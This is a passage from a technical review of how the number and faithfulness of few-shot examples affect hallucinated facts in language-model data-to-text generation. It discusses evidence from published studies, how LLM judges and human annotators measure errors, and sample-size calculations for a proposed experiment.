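Liu disagrees with Du and colleagues about whether length alone lowers accuracy. In one experiment, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model but kept the distance between the information and the question, and accuracy still fell. Liu repeated this with the codes. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points when neutral filler was hidden, but did not fall when the same filler was visible. Hiding text may therefore create a kind of gap that was absent from the model's training, which would make it a poor test of length. But Liu also found that visible blanks sharply lowered scores on multiple-choice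 questions, so length may still matter for tasks that need reasoning.

### Imitation of the examples

A model can also make errors because it follows the examples too closely. This explanation fits the ToTTo results better than length or rival values do, because one example is enough to show a style. LLaDA's BLEU score jumped with the first example and then stayed almost flat, which suggests that the model learned little more about the reference texts' style from later examples. If those texts contain names that their records lack, as some in ToTTo do, the model may also learn to add names that are not in the record.

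The weakest models imitated the format of the prompt. After its claim about the footballer, GPT-2 started a new table headed "Argentine films of 1960" and began to describe it. In the prompt, another table followed each description, so the model continued the pattern and made up a record as well as a description. A program can remove this kind of error by cutting off the output at the word "Table", but that method cannot remove an invented actor from an otherwise normal sentence.

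Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*, also suspect that models stick too closely to examples. They had Mistral 7B classify table rows, for instance by whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Averaged over nine datasets, scores for all four prompting methods rose with the number of examples up to 16, then gradually fell. Scores fell less for methods that also gave the model general rules, such as that people with more education tend to earn more.

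The rules may have helped because they stated what the examples had in common. For the festivals, the equivalent would be a line such as "Give the fee only if the table lists one" above the examples. But a label is very different from a description, and Yuan and colleagues did not directly test whether imitation caused the decline. Their method also starts with the examples that a separate program finds easiest to classify, so adding more examples means adding harder ones.

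A useful control is to replace the examples with other text of the same length. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports this comparison for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, using questions with truthful answers as examples to make the model more honest. Honesty rose well above the baseline but started to drop at 32 examples, so the researchers used 16. Most of the improvement came from making the prompt longer, whatever the added text contained. None of the data-to-text experiments described here has this control, so an effect credited to the examples could partly come from the extra text.

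### Dozens or thousands of examples

No published study appears to have tested many-shot prompts on data-to-text generation and checked the output against the records. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama models on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose steadily until the prompt had about 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total, and then levelled off. Llama 3.3 70B did better with fewer examples, but its accuracy dropped at the largest number.

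So many examples could help with 77 categories because it takes 77 just to show each category once, and each new example can show a distinction that the model has not seen. Writing a festival description involves far fewer details to learn, so the hundredth example is likely to repeat what an earlier one showed.

The same study found that the gains from more examples depend heavily on the task. More examples clearly helped with extracting information from documents but brought only small gains in translation, the task that most resembles writing from a record. On a set of difficult science questions, adding examples with written-out reasoning stopped helping after four, and accuracy then declined.

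How the researchers chose the examples also mattered. Those most similar to the customer's message worked best in small numbers, but their advantage shrank as the prompt grew, and randomly chosen examples then did better. Upasani and colleagues think a large set of similar examples is too repetitive. Changing only the order of the examples changed accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, so a difference of that size between two prompts may not be caused by the number of examples.

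Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, call the decline in performance from too many examples "over-prompting". They found it in some of the models they used to classify software requirements, and the best number of examples differed between models.

### Stronger models

It would be convenient if only weak models suffered from extra examples. The evidence on classification does not support such a simple rule. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The scores are F1, which combines how many articles of each topic a model finds with how often it is right when it names that topic, on a scale of 0 to 100:

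| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 89 | 90 | 92 | 92 | 90 | 91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 82 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 86 | 87 | 84 | 84 | 55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88 | 69 | 82 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 76 | 64 | 72 | 79 | 78 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score but lost 27 points with two examples. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points with two but lost nearly all of that gain with eight. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) studied a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, more examples hardly changed the scores of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral but improved those of Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

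Scoring errors can also account for part of an apparent decline. Dwivedi and Soni's first program for reading the answers failed on some longer replies, which made the drop for Llama 3.3 70B look much worse than it was. The table shows the corrected scores. A similar fault could affect data-to-text experiments if a model starts adding labels or a second description, as GPT-2 did.

The best current models have little room to improve at writing from records. In tests by Kochelka and colleagues with no examples in the prompt, the main judge found additions in fewer than 1% of the two large models' texts. Examples could prevent only those few errors, but they could introduce new ones. How often they do is unknown, because no published study appears to have varied the number of examples for a 2026 frontier model and checked its descriptions against the records. Priyanka and colleagues varied the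 number for GPT-5-mini, a smaller current model, but measured only similarity to the reference texts.

Some evidence suggests that strong models still imitate mistakes in their prompts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares conversations that include the model's earlier answers with the same conversations with those answers removed. In some cases, errors from an earlier answer carried over into later ones, even with GPT-5.2, a frontier model at the time. Claude Opus 4.5 marked these cases and a person reviewed them, but they are individual cases and do not give a rate. An earlier answer also differs from a worked example, although both show the model a finished text that it may treat as correct.

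## Whether the content of the examples matters more than their number

If a model can carry over a mistake from its own earlier answer, it may also copy patterns from its examples. On this third view, the number of examples matters less than how closely their texts stick to their records. Texts with facts that aren't in the record encourage the model to add such facts too, and texts that keep to the record discourage it. A study that counts examples without checking their texts against the records could find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on where the examples came from.

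### The same number of examples, with and without added facts

Both prompts below start with the original instruction and table, and both contain two examples. In the first, the descriptions use only the table:

```
Festival: Alder
Description: Alder had 12 concerts and 4,200 visitors.

Festival: Birch
Description: Birch had 9 concerts and 6,100 visitors.

Festival: Cedar
Description:
```

In the second, each description also names a performer:

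```
Festival: Alder
Description: Alder had 12 concerts and 4,200 visitors. The main act was Mira Holt.

Festival: Birch
Description: Birch had 9 concerts and 6,100 visitors. The main act was Jonas Feld.

Festival: Cedar
Description:
```

The table has no field for performers. Whoever wrote the second pair may have been at both festivals, and both names may be correct, but the prompt doesn't show where the names came from. A model that follows the pattern has to make up a name for Cedar. The prompt still includes the instruction to use only facts from the table, but the examples contradict it.

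The first prompt has a drawback too, because its examples leave out the fee even though the table lists one for both festivals. A model could learn to omit fees altogether.

### Reference texts with facts that the record lacks

Most studies take their examples from a dataset whose reference texts often contain facts missing from the records. Researchers call this source-reference divergence. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a restaurant description that includes the phrase "is reasonably priced", although the record contains no price.

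Merimi and colleagues give a clear case from ToTTo. The record was "Year: 2016 Title: Kids in Love Role: Evelyn", and the reference text was "Alma Jodorowsky had the role of Evelyn in the 2016 film Kids in Love." The row looks like part of a filmography on an actor's own page, where the page title would give the name. The researchers kept only the highlighted cells, which probably removed it. Three of the five models named somebody else:

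| Text | Performer |
|---|---|
| Reference text | Alma Jodorowsky |
| LLaDA | Maisie Williams |
| LLaDA, fine-tuned | Colin Hanks |
| MDLM | Olivia Wilson |

The other two models went off topic. GPT-2 wrote about the population of a township, and GPT-Neo gave the film's title correctly but then went on to an unrelated table.

The same thing happened with the 1987 film *Irupatham Noottandu*. The record again gave a role but no performer, and the reference text named Mohanlal. With five examples in the prompt, LLaDA named Sivaji Ganesan and its fine-tuned version named Suresh Rajikumar.

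The examples in these prompts came from the same dataset. If the researchers chose the most similar records, as their appendix describes, the examples for *Kids in Love* were probably other rows with a film, a year and a role. Many of their reference texts would then have named a performer who was missing from the row, and a model that imitated them would have had to name one too. This could explain why entailment fell as BLEU rose, but it is only an inference, because Merimi and colleagues did not compare faithful examples with unfaithful ones. Their prompt asked for a "faithful description", so if the explanation is right, the examples affected the output more than that instruction did.

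The fine-tuned LLaDA, which was trained on ToTTo's reference texts, offers weak support. People found a wrong name or other entity in 12 of its 30 texts (40%), compared with 7 of 30 (23%) for the original model.

### Divergence and factual consistency

Mahapatra and Garain tested whether divergence goes together with errors. They fine-tuned models on several datasets and calculated the divergence between each test record s and its reference text r:

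div(s, r) = 1 - LCS(s, r) / max(|s|, |r|)

|s| and |r| are the lengths in words. LCS is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The *Kids in Love* record and its reference text share four such words, "2016", "Kids", "in" and "Love". The reference text has 14 words, so the divergence is 1 - 4/14, or 0.71.

But the formula doesn't distinguish added facts from changes of wording. For the record "Argentine films of 1950 : Don Fulgencio", the reference text is "'Don Fulgencio' is a 1950 Argentinian film", which adds no facts. Two of its seven words appear in the record in the same order, so its divergence is 1 - 2/7, which is also 0.71.

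The researchers sorted the test records of three datasets into five groups, from low to high divergence, and evaluated six models from the T5, OPT and Llama 2 families. Factual consistency fell in all six models as divergence rose, though it fell less on the restaurant data. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. A journal version, *A comprehensive study on factual consistency in LLMs for data-to-text generation* (2025), reports the same conclusion.

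This is weak evidence for the third view. The study did not test in-context examples, and it measured divergence in the test data. A model isn't given the reference texts for test records, so it can't have learned from them to add facts. Mahapatra and Garain scored the outputs largely against those reference texts, so part of the fall may come from the scoring. If the reference text for Cedar omits the visitors, for example, a faithful output that mentions all 5,300 of them would lose points.

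### Faithful and unfaithful training texts

An older fine-tuning experiment, in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), comes much closer to a direct test. It varied both the number and the faithfulness of the training texts, which were about four sentences long and paired with tables about people. A program picked out names, places, dates and similar items in each text and searched the table for them. The researchers then trained BART, a small language model, on either the texts with the fewest items missing from their tables or a random sample of the same size.

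| Training texts | Choice | Unmatched items per output | Table entries covered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | Random | 4.4 | 88.7% | 11.2 |
| | Most faithful | 0.5 | 90.3% | 7.4 |
| 5% | Random | 5.8 | 98.4% | 26.8 |
| | Most faithful | 0.8 | 98.9% | 11.8 |
| 10% | Random | 6.0 | 98.6% | 26.8 |
| | Most faithful | 1.1 | 99.2% | 12.5 |

The third column is the published rate per word multiplied by the average output length. Using ten times as many random texts raised the number of unmatched items per output from 4.4 to 6.0, while choosing faithful texts cut it to about 1 or less. Part of the difference is because the models trained on faithful texts wrote shorter descriptions, but they also produced only about a fifth as many unmatched items per word. They covered slightly more of the table, so they did not become more faithful by leaving things out.

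BLEU went the other way, probably because many reference texts in the test data contain facts that the table lacks.

How a text is made faithful also matters. Liu and colleagues noticed that unsupported facts tended to come near the end of a text, so in another test they kept only the first sentence. BART's unmatched items fell from about 10 to 4 per 100 words, but its coverage of table entries dropped from 98% to 75%. For someone preparing examples, this suggests deleting only the unsupported facts, much as Iravani and Conrad did when they edited biographies by hand.

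Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and uses far more texts than fit into an ordinary prompt, so the effect may differ in size with a handful of in-context examples. The count also misses unsupported statements that contain no name or date, such as a claim that someone was widely respected.

### Examples with the same fields

Besides editing examples, a prompt writer can choose them to suit the record. For the 2024 GEM shared task, a data-to-text generation competition, Mayank Jobanputra and Vera Demberg built a system that looks for examples with the same properties as the new record and a similar number of triples. It ignores whether the records are about similar people or places.

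This rule would lead to a good choice among the festivals. Cedar's record, written as triples, has concerts and visitors but no fee. Alder and Birch have both of those properties plus a third triple for the fee. Dogwood's fee is also blank, so it has exactly the same two properties as Cedar, and the program would put it first.

In *Team SaarLST at the GEM’24 D2T Task*, Jobanputra and Demberg describe the system as few-shot but don't give the number of examples. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, wrote most of the texts, with Command-R as a fallback.

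The official results come from Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*. People rated texts about true, altered and fictional records on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score means fewer additions or omissions. Each kind had 360 records, half based on DBpedia and half on Wikidata. The closest competing system, DipInfo-UniTo, combined rules with versions of Mistral 7B, one of them fine-tuned.

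| Records | Additions: Jobanputra and Demberg | Additions: DipInfo-UniTo | Omissions: Jobanputra and Demberg | Omissions: DipInfo-UniTo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5.88 | 5.82 | 5.99 | 5.63 |
| Altered | 5.33 | 5.54 | 5.72 | 5.58 |
| Fictional | 5.76 | 5.43 | 5.95 | 5.55 |
| All | 5.66 | 5.60 | 5.89 | 5.58 |

The retrieval system was clearly better at including everything in the record. Its lead in avoiding additions was statistically significant only for the fictional records, and it scored slightly lower than the other system on the altered records.

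The best test, which uses altered records, doesn't support Jobanputra and Demberg's suggestion that well-matched examples help a model follow the record when it conflicts with what the model has learned. Their system's score for additions fell by 0.55 points from true to altered records, about twice as much as DipInfo-UniTo's.

The two researchers also suggest that the choice of examples may matter more than the strength of the model. The competition results can't show this, because no entry used the same model with random examples or with none. Sedoc and colleagues found that systems with more resources usually ranked higher, and Mixtral was larger than the models in most rival systems. The one entry that used GPT-4 covered only the DBpedia records. Its score for additions on those records, 5.62, was not significantly different from the retrieval system's 5.50.

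Another result counts against the idea that models simply imitate their examples. On the true DBpedia records, human-written texts from WebNLG scored 5.05 for additions and the retrieval system scored 5.61, where a higher score means fewer additions. If the system's examples resembled those texts, the model added less than its examples did. But Sedoc and colleagues suspect that awkward wording lowers accuracy ratings, and the human texts also scored lower for fluency.

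### Values that leak from an example

Even an example that matches its own record exactly can introduce errors if the model copies its values into the text for another record.

Similar examples seem to increase the risk of copying. In classification, *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model tends to give the label of the example that most resembles the new input. *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (2024) studied chatbots with assigned personalities, using examples that all had the same context as the new request. Once the prompt had more than five examples, the replies in them began to repeat, and the model's output became more like those replies until it copied one outright. A prompt with several near-identical festival descriptions could lead to similar copying.

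*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) includes cases in which the model copies a wrong answer, such as "Earth", from an example and gives it for a different question. Even loosely related words can influence the output. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), every model tested tended to reflect irrelevant parts of the prompt in its output, and models trained to follow instructions did so more than others.

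*PersistBench* (2026) measured how often a related kind of leak occurs. Some chatbots store facts about a user, and these can turn up in answers to unrelated requests. The table shows the share of test cases with a leak in a single answer and in at least one of three:

| Model | One answer | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.0% | 59.0% |
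| gpt-oss-120b | 33.5% | 59.5% |

The large gaps between models suggest that a prompt safe with one may not be safe with another. But the rates don't apply to data-to-text generation, because a chatbot is supposed to use stored facts in some of its answers, whereas a fee from another festival is never right for Cedar.

Priyanka and colleagues hand-checked 110 texts written from records with examples and found no contradictions or wrong names. If values leaked from the examples had replaced correct ones in more than about 3% of texts, the sample would probably have included at least one such text. This rough limit doesn't cover blank fields, where a leaked value would count as an addition.

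A program can catch many leaks by searching each output for values that appear in the examples but not in the new record. This works best when the values in the examples are unusual, such as a fee of 18.37 euros, because a model is unlikely to produce them by chance.

### Templates with placeholders

A more thorough solution is to keep the model from writing the values at all. Vejvar and Fujimoto (2023), in *ASPIRO*, had language models write short templates, into which a program can then insert the values. The method works as follows:

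1. The model receives one or two triples with the same property, such as "World Trade Center | architect | Minoru Yamasaki".
2. It writes a template, such as "`<object>` is the architect of `<subject>`."
3. A program checks that the template contains each of the two placeholders exactly once and no others.
4. If the check fails, the program sends the template back with a description of the fault, up to a fixed number of times.
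5. An optional last step compares the template's words with the name of the property. If they differ too much, a model suggests a correction.

The paper calls its method "any-shot", but its shots are these repeated attempts, not in-context examples. The prompts do contain worked examples, though, and they differ in a revealing way. An older prompt has four examples of ordinary sentences, such as "Michael was born in the USA", and a program has to replace the names with placeholders afterwards. The new prompt has a single example, which shows a finished template. These are the numbers of faulty templates out of 4,299:

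| Model | Examples in the prompt | First attempt | After up to five retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Four sentences | 996 | 497 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | One template | 194 | 80 |
| text-davinci-003 | One template | 94 | 25 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the single template led to about a fifth as many faults as the four sentences. This fits the view that content matters more than number, but much of the gain may come from the new prompt also asking for a more structured answer. The faults are missing or extra placeholders, not false claims. Retries did not always help. On WebNLG, 79 of 354 templates were faulty both before and after five retries.

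Placeholders rule out some errors completely and leave others untouched:

| Error | Prevented? |
|---|---|
| Wrong digit or misspelled name | Yes |
| Value from an example or from the model's memory | Yes, if the template contains only placeholders |
| Invented fee for a blank field | Yes, if the program skips blank fields |
| Reversed relation | No |
| Unsupported wording, such as "the popular festival" | No |
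| Wrong ranking or total | No, unless code computes it first |

The template "`<subject>` is the architect of `<object>`" would pass the placeholder check even though it reverses the roles, making the World Trade Center the architect of Minoru Yamasaki. Vejvar and Fujimoto acknowledge that their method has no specific safeguard against this. One bad template affects every record that uses it, but a person can check 354 templates before publication much more easily than thousands of finished texts.

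Texts made from single-triple templates are often choppy. A language model can smooth them at the end, but this gives it another chance to change the values. Two entries in the GEM competition used handwritten rules, and one of them then had a small language model rephrase the result. That entry scored higher for fluency (5.07 against 4.60) but much lower for avoiding additions (4.31 against 5.24) and omissions (4.47 against 5.57). The two sets of rules also differed, so the rephrasing may not explain the whole gap.

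Using a program to insert values is still useful with newer systems. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang studied a travel assistant that had to present flight data it had already received. When such systems rewrite the data, they can give wrong times, shorten names or drop rows without warning the user.

### Varying number and faithfulness separately

The three views make different predictions about an experiment that varies both the number of examples and their faithfulness:

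| View | More faithful examples | More examples with added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Examples reduce errors | Fewer errors | Fewer errors |
| More examples do nothing or do harm | No change or more errors | No change or more errors |
| Content matters more than number | Fewer errors or no change | More errors |

Merimi and colleagues varied the number of examples without controlling their faithfulness, and Iravani and Conrad changed the number and content together, so neither study can show whether content matters more than number.

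Rows like the one for *Kids in Love* would suit such an experiment. Researchers could prepare three versions of each example:

- The text names the performer, but the record doesn't.
- The text names the performer, and so does the record.
- Neither the text nor the record names the performer.

The first two versions have identical texts, so style could not explain a difference in their results. The third is necessary because a model given examples that all name a performer might always name one, even if each example's record lists the name. All the test records would lack a performer, so any name in the output would count as a fabrication.

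Testing each version with one, three and ten examples, plus a prompt without examples, would take ten prompts. If faithful examples cut the share of texts with a fabrication from 10% to 2%, a fivefold drop similar to the per-word drop in the BART experiment, about 140 texts per prompt would be enough to detect the difference. The total would be 1,400 short texts, each of which would take only a few seconds to check for a performer's name.

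## Whether the answer depends on how errors are measured

An invented performer is easy to detect if no record lists a performer, but most errors are harder to detect. Two measures can also give opposite results for the same texts. When Merimi and colleagues added one example to LLaDA's prompt, its BLEU score nearly doubled but its entailment score fell. In the LogicNLG test by Zhao and colleagues, examples helped GPT-4 according to some automatic checkers but not others. Judging whether examples reduce errors therefore requires knowing which errors each measure can miss.

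### One wrong ranking, five measures

Suppose a model writes this about Cedar:

> Cedar had 15 concerts and was the best attended of the three festivals.

The number of concerts is right, but Birch had 6,100 visitors and Cedar only 5,300. Suppose also that the reference text is:

> Cedar had 15 concerts and was the second best attended of the three festivals.

A second model writes "Cedar had 15 concerts and ranked second by attendance." This is true. To compute BLEU, a program counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference text, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. With the full stop counted as a word, the two sentences get these scores:

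| | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 14 of 14 | 7 of 10 |
| Two-word sequences | 12 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| Three-word sequences | 10 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Four-word sequences | 8 of 11 | 2 of 7 |
| Length penalty | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 81 | 26 |

The false sentence gets three times the score of the true one because it lacks only the word "second". Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which evens out some of these accidents, but omitting a word still lowers the score only slightly, even when the omission reverses the meaning. Additions can also raise the score, as on WikiBio. If the reference text gave a fee of 20 euros, an output that invents the same fee would usually score higher than one without it.

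An entailment model checks a sentence against the table and needs no reference text. To reject "best attended", it has to find the visitors column and compare three numbers, the same task the first model failed. If it receives only Cedar's row, it can't make the comparison. Onderková and colleagues compared the results of two entailment models made for tables, TAPAS and TAPEX, with the errors that people had marked. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. TAPEX seemed to work better on simple statements than on ones that required more computation.

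These weak correlations changed the conclusion about how models handle new Wikipedia tables. Most of the models had worse TAPEX scores on the new tables than on the older ones, but the human annotators found the opposite for tables with the same mix of topics.

Question-based scores such as QAFactEval depend on which questions the program generates. From the false sentence, it might generate questions about how many concerts Cedar had and how many festivals there were. The table and the sentence give the same answers, so the sentence gets a perfect score. If the program also generates a question about which festival was the best attended, the answer from the table is Birch, and the sentence scores two out of three. The error could still be missed if the question-answering model wrongly extracts "Cedar" from the table.

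An LLM judge can list the three attendance figures and compare them before giving a mark, though it can misread the table too. In the study by Onderková and colleagues, the marks from Llama 3.3 70B correlated with the human annotations at 0.53. This is far better than the table checkers, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A careful person with the table will mark "best attended" as wrong. But one annotator may highlight only "best", another may highlight everything after "and", and a third may check only the 15 and miss the error.

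### People as the yardstick

Most studies treat human annotation as the standard for the other measures, so it matters how well people agree with each other. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same generated summaries. In one set they marked similar numbers of passages, 176 and 154, but often different ones. The study measured their overlap with F1, which is 1 if both people marked exactly the same things and 0 if they had nothing in common. F1 was 0.34, or 0.20 if the type of error also had to match. In a second set the figures were 0.28 and 0.11. The language model Gemma 3 marked only 85 passages in the first set and agreed with the first annotator less than the second person did, with F1 scores of 0.16 and 0.07.

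People may still agree on which system is worse. Song and colleagues had three experts mark errors, then compared how many each expert found per system. Agreement was 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers comparing prompts mainly need reliable totals like these. But error counts can differ much more between two systems than between one model given three examples and the same model given ten, so annotators who rank systems consistently might not rank prompts consistently.

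Some disagreement comes from the definition of an error. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, points out that texts can contain inferences that are likely but not certain. For example, a description of Cedar might say that the festival lasted more than one day. This is probably right, since there were 15 concerts, but the table has no dates. One annotator will mark the claim as an error and another will accept it. Prompt examples that contain similar inferences could therefore raise the error count under a strict rule but not under a lenient one. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025), a survey of 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, found no consistent definition. Many of the studies did not report their guidelines or how well the annotators agreed.

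A stricter definition of error may not solve the problem. Van Deemter proposed a logic-based classification of errors. In a doctoral thesis that van Deemter supervised, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, Calò (2026) then had people and language models apply a logic-based framework to real data-to-text outputs. The people reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the type of data. The models showed potential for the task, which could make it possible to annotate far more texts.

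In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers settled disagreements between human annotators and language models about errors in summaries. They mostly sided with the models, especially when the models had given detailed reasons and pointed to specific passages. But the study found that seeing these reasons could influence the reviewers, so their verdicts are not an independent check. It would be safer to have people mark the texts before they see what the model wrote.

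### Two judges and the same texts

The nine models wrote 102,492 texts for Kochelka and colleagues, too many for people to read, so the researchers compared five possible LLM judges with their own marks for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. They first marked 540 texts and repeatedly adjusted the judge's instructions, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to bring its marks closer to theirs. They then kept the instructions fixed and marked another 108 texts as a held-out sample.

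They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which one can write like this:

```
            average squared gap between the judge's and the human marks
kappa = 1 - ------------------------------------------------------------
            the same average after shuffling the judge's marks at random
```

Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and marks that agree no better than shuffled ones give about 0. Because kappa squares the gap between the two marks, a judge that gives a 1 where a person gave a 5 is penalized 16 times as much as one that gives a 4. Kappa also corrects for agreement expected by chance. If people give 90% of the texts a 5, a judge that always answers 5 will match them 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

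| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning texts | Kappa, 108 held-out texts | Same mark as the researchers, held-out texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

DeepSeek came last on the tuning texts even though the researchers had written the instructions with its help, and it did much worse on the held-out texts. The instructions were probably fitted too closely to the first 540 texts. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the researchers but would have cost too much for the full set, so they chose Kimi K3 as the main judge.

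The choice of judge changed the size of the main result. The penalty for altered facts was 0.049 points with Kimi as the judge and 0.177 with DeepSeek. Both marked the same texts, so the difference can come only from the judges. With DeepSeek alone, the researchers could have concluded that models clearly resist false records. This problem would have been hard to foresee from DeepSeek's overall agreement with human marks, since 80.9% of its marks on the tuning texts were within one point of the human ones.

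Even Kimi's marks were biased towards texts about true records. On the 648 texts that the researchers also marked, Kimi's marks were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true records, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for altered ones. The difference in bias between true and altered records, 0.19 points, is almost four times the penalty measured with Kimi's marks. One can't simply subtract this difference, because the researchers deliberately picked many poor texts for the sample, but it means that the actual penalty could be zero.

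Random mistakes by a judge largely cancel out over thousands of texts, but a bias that differs between the two conditions does not. The same thing could happen in a comparison of prompts. Suppose a judge catches 70% of faulty texts and also flags 5% of the faultless ones. If 10% of the texts written without examples have an error, the judge flags 11.5% of them:

0.70 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 11.5%

Suppose examples prevent no errors but make the wording plainer, so that the judge flags only 2% of the error-free texts. The share of all texts it flags falls to 8.8%, and the examples appear to have removed a quarter of the errors. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones separately for each number of examples, because a single kappa for the whole study can't reveal the bias.

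The definition of the score can have the same effect. In the test by Kochelka and colleagues, the faithfulness score also covered texts in the wrong language and triples that a model had simply repeated. Many of the biggest disagreements between the two judges, where one gave a 1 and the other a 5, were about these problems of form, and about 80% of them involved texts in Upper Sorbian. Examples are good at fixing form, as Schneider and colleagues found with LLaMA. A score that combines form and accuracy would therefore rise with the first examples even if the number of false claims stayed the same.

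Scores can also depend on what the judge is told. When Kochelka and colleagues told DeepSeek whether each record was true, fictional or altered, 23.5% of its marks changed, its average mark rose by 0.148 points, and it agreed less with people. Some of the marks would have changed anyway, since 11.1% changed when the researchers ran the same instructions twice. The information had little or no effect on Kimi, which changed 11.1% of its marks when given it and 8.9% in a plain rerun. In a study of examples, the judge should likewise see only the record and the output. A judge that sees the whole prompt can detect how many examples there were, and it might accept a fee of 18 euros for Cedar because Alder's description contains one.

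### How many texts a comparison needs

A small sample can mislead even when the measure is perfect. In the human evaluation by Merimi and colleagues, 47% of LLaDA's 30 texts were faithful, compared with 27% of the fine-tuned version's. The 95% confidence intervals are about 30% to 64% and about 14% to 44%, respectively. If the two models were equally faithful and the texts independent, a gap of 20 points or more would still occur about one time in ten.

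Smaller effects need far more texts. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of faulty texts with two different prompts. The number of independent texts needed for each prompt is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p1 - p2)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 texts per prompt. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so small improvements take many more texts to confirm. For a strong model that makes an error in 1% of its texts, detecting a fall to 0.5% would take almost 4,700 texts per prompt.

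These numbers hold only if every error is found and nothing else is flagged. With the judge in the earlier example, which has a 70% detection rate and 5% false alarms, the fall from 10% to 7% would be measured as a fall from 11.5% to 9.55%. Detecting this smaller fall would take about 3,900 texts per prompt instead of 1,350, even if the judge had no bias towards either prompt.

Using the same records with both prompts can bring the number down. Some records cause errors with any prompt, perhaps because a field is blank or many values look alike, and others almost never do. With separate sets of records, one prompt may get more of the hard ones by chance. With the same records, both prompts face the same difficulties, and only the records where the outcomes differ count. Suppose the results are as follows:

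| | Error with examples | No error with examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without examples | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| No error without examples | 2% | 88% | 90% |
| Total | 7% | 93% | 100% |

The error rate again falls from 10% to 7%, but the examples prevent an error in 5% of the records and introduce one in 2%, so the outcome changes for only 7% of them. A test for paired results, such as McNemar's, then needs about 610 records, each described once with each prompt. The reduction depends on how strongly the two prompts' errors on the same record are correlated. If they were independent, the test would still need about 1,350 records.

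Repeated texts about one record are worth less than texts about new records. Suppose each record has ten texts, and errors in texts about the same record have a correlation of 0.5. Each text then carries much less new information, and 1,350 texts are worth only about 245 independent ones:

1,350 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 245

To account for this, Kochelka and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by drawing records at random 10,000 times, keeping each record's texts together. The same method works for comparing prompts. If researchers treated the ten texts as independent, their intervals would be far too narrow.

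### A test that varies the number of examples

A sound test would keep the model, its settings, the instruction and the test records fixed, and change only the examples. Keeping the records fixed matters a great deal because, in the TAPEX scores collected by Onderková and colleagues, changing the mix of topics had a stronger effect than using new tables. The test could use 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples in nested sets, where each set contains all the examples from the smaller ones. If four examples then do better than two, the improvement can't come from replacing a bad example with a good one.

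One nested series is not enough, since its first example might be unusually helpful or harmful. Researchers could draw ten series at random from a larger pool and shuffle the order within each set, because order alone changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points in the test by Upasani and colleagues. To limit the number of runs, they could use each series for a different tenth of the 610 records. If the results vary a lot between series, they would need more series, because adding records wouldn't help much.

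As in the experiment with film performers, every example should come in a faithful and an unfaithful version. Both versions should have the same text, which here mentions a fee. Testing six different example counts in both versions, plus the prompt without examples, gives 13 conditions and 7,930 texts. One more condition, with neutral text as long as the 32 examples, would show how much of the effect comes from prompt length.

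The results should then keep four kinds of error apart:

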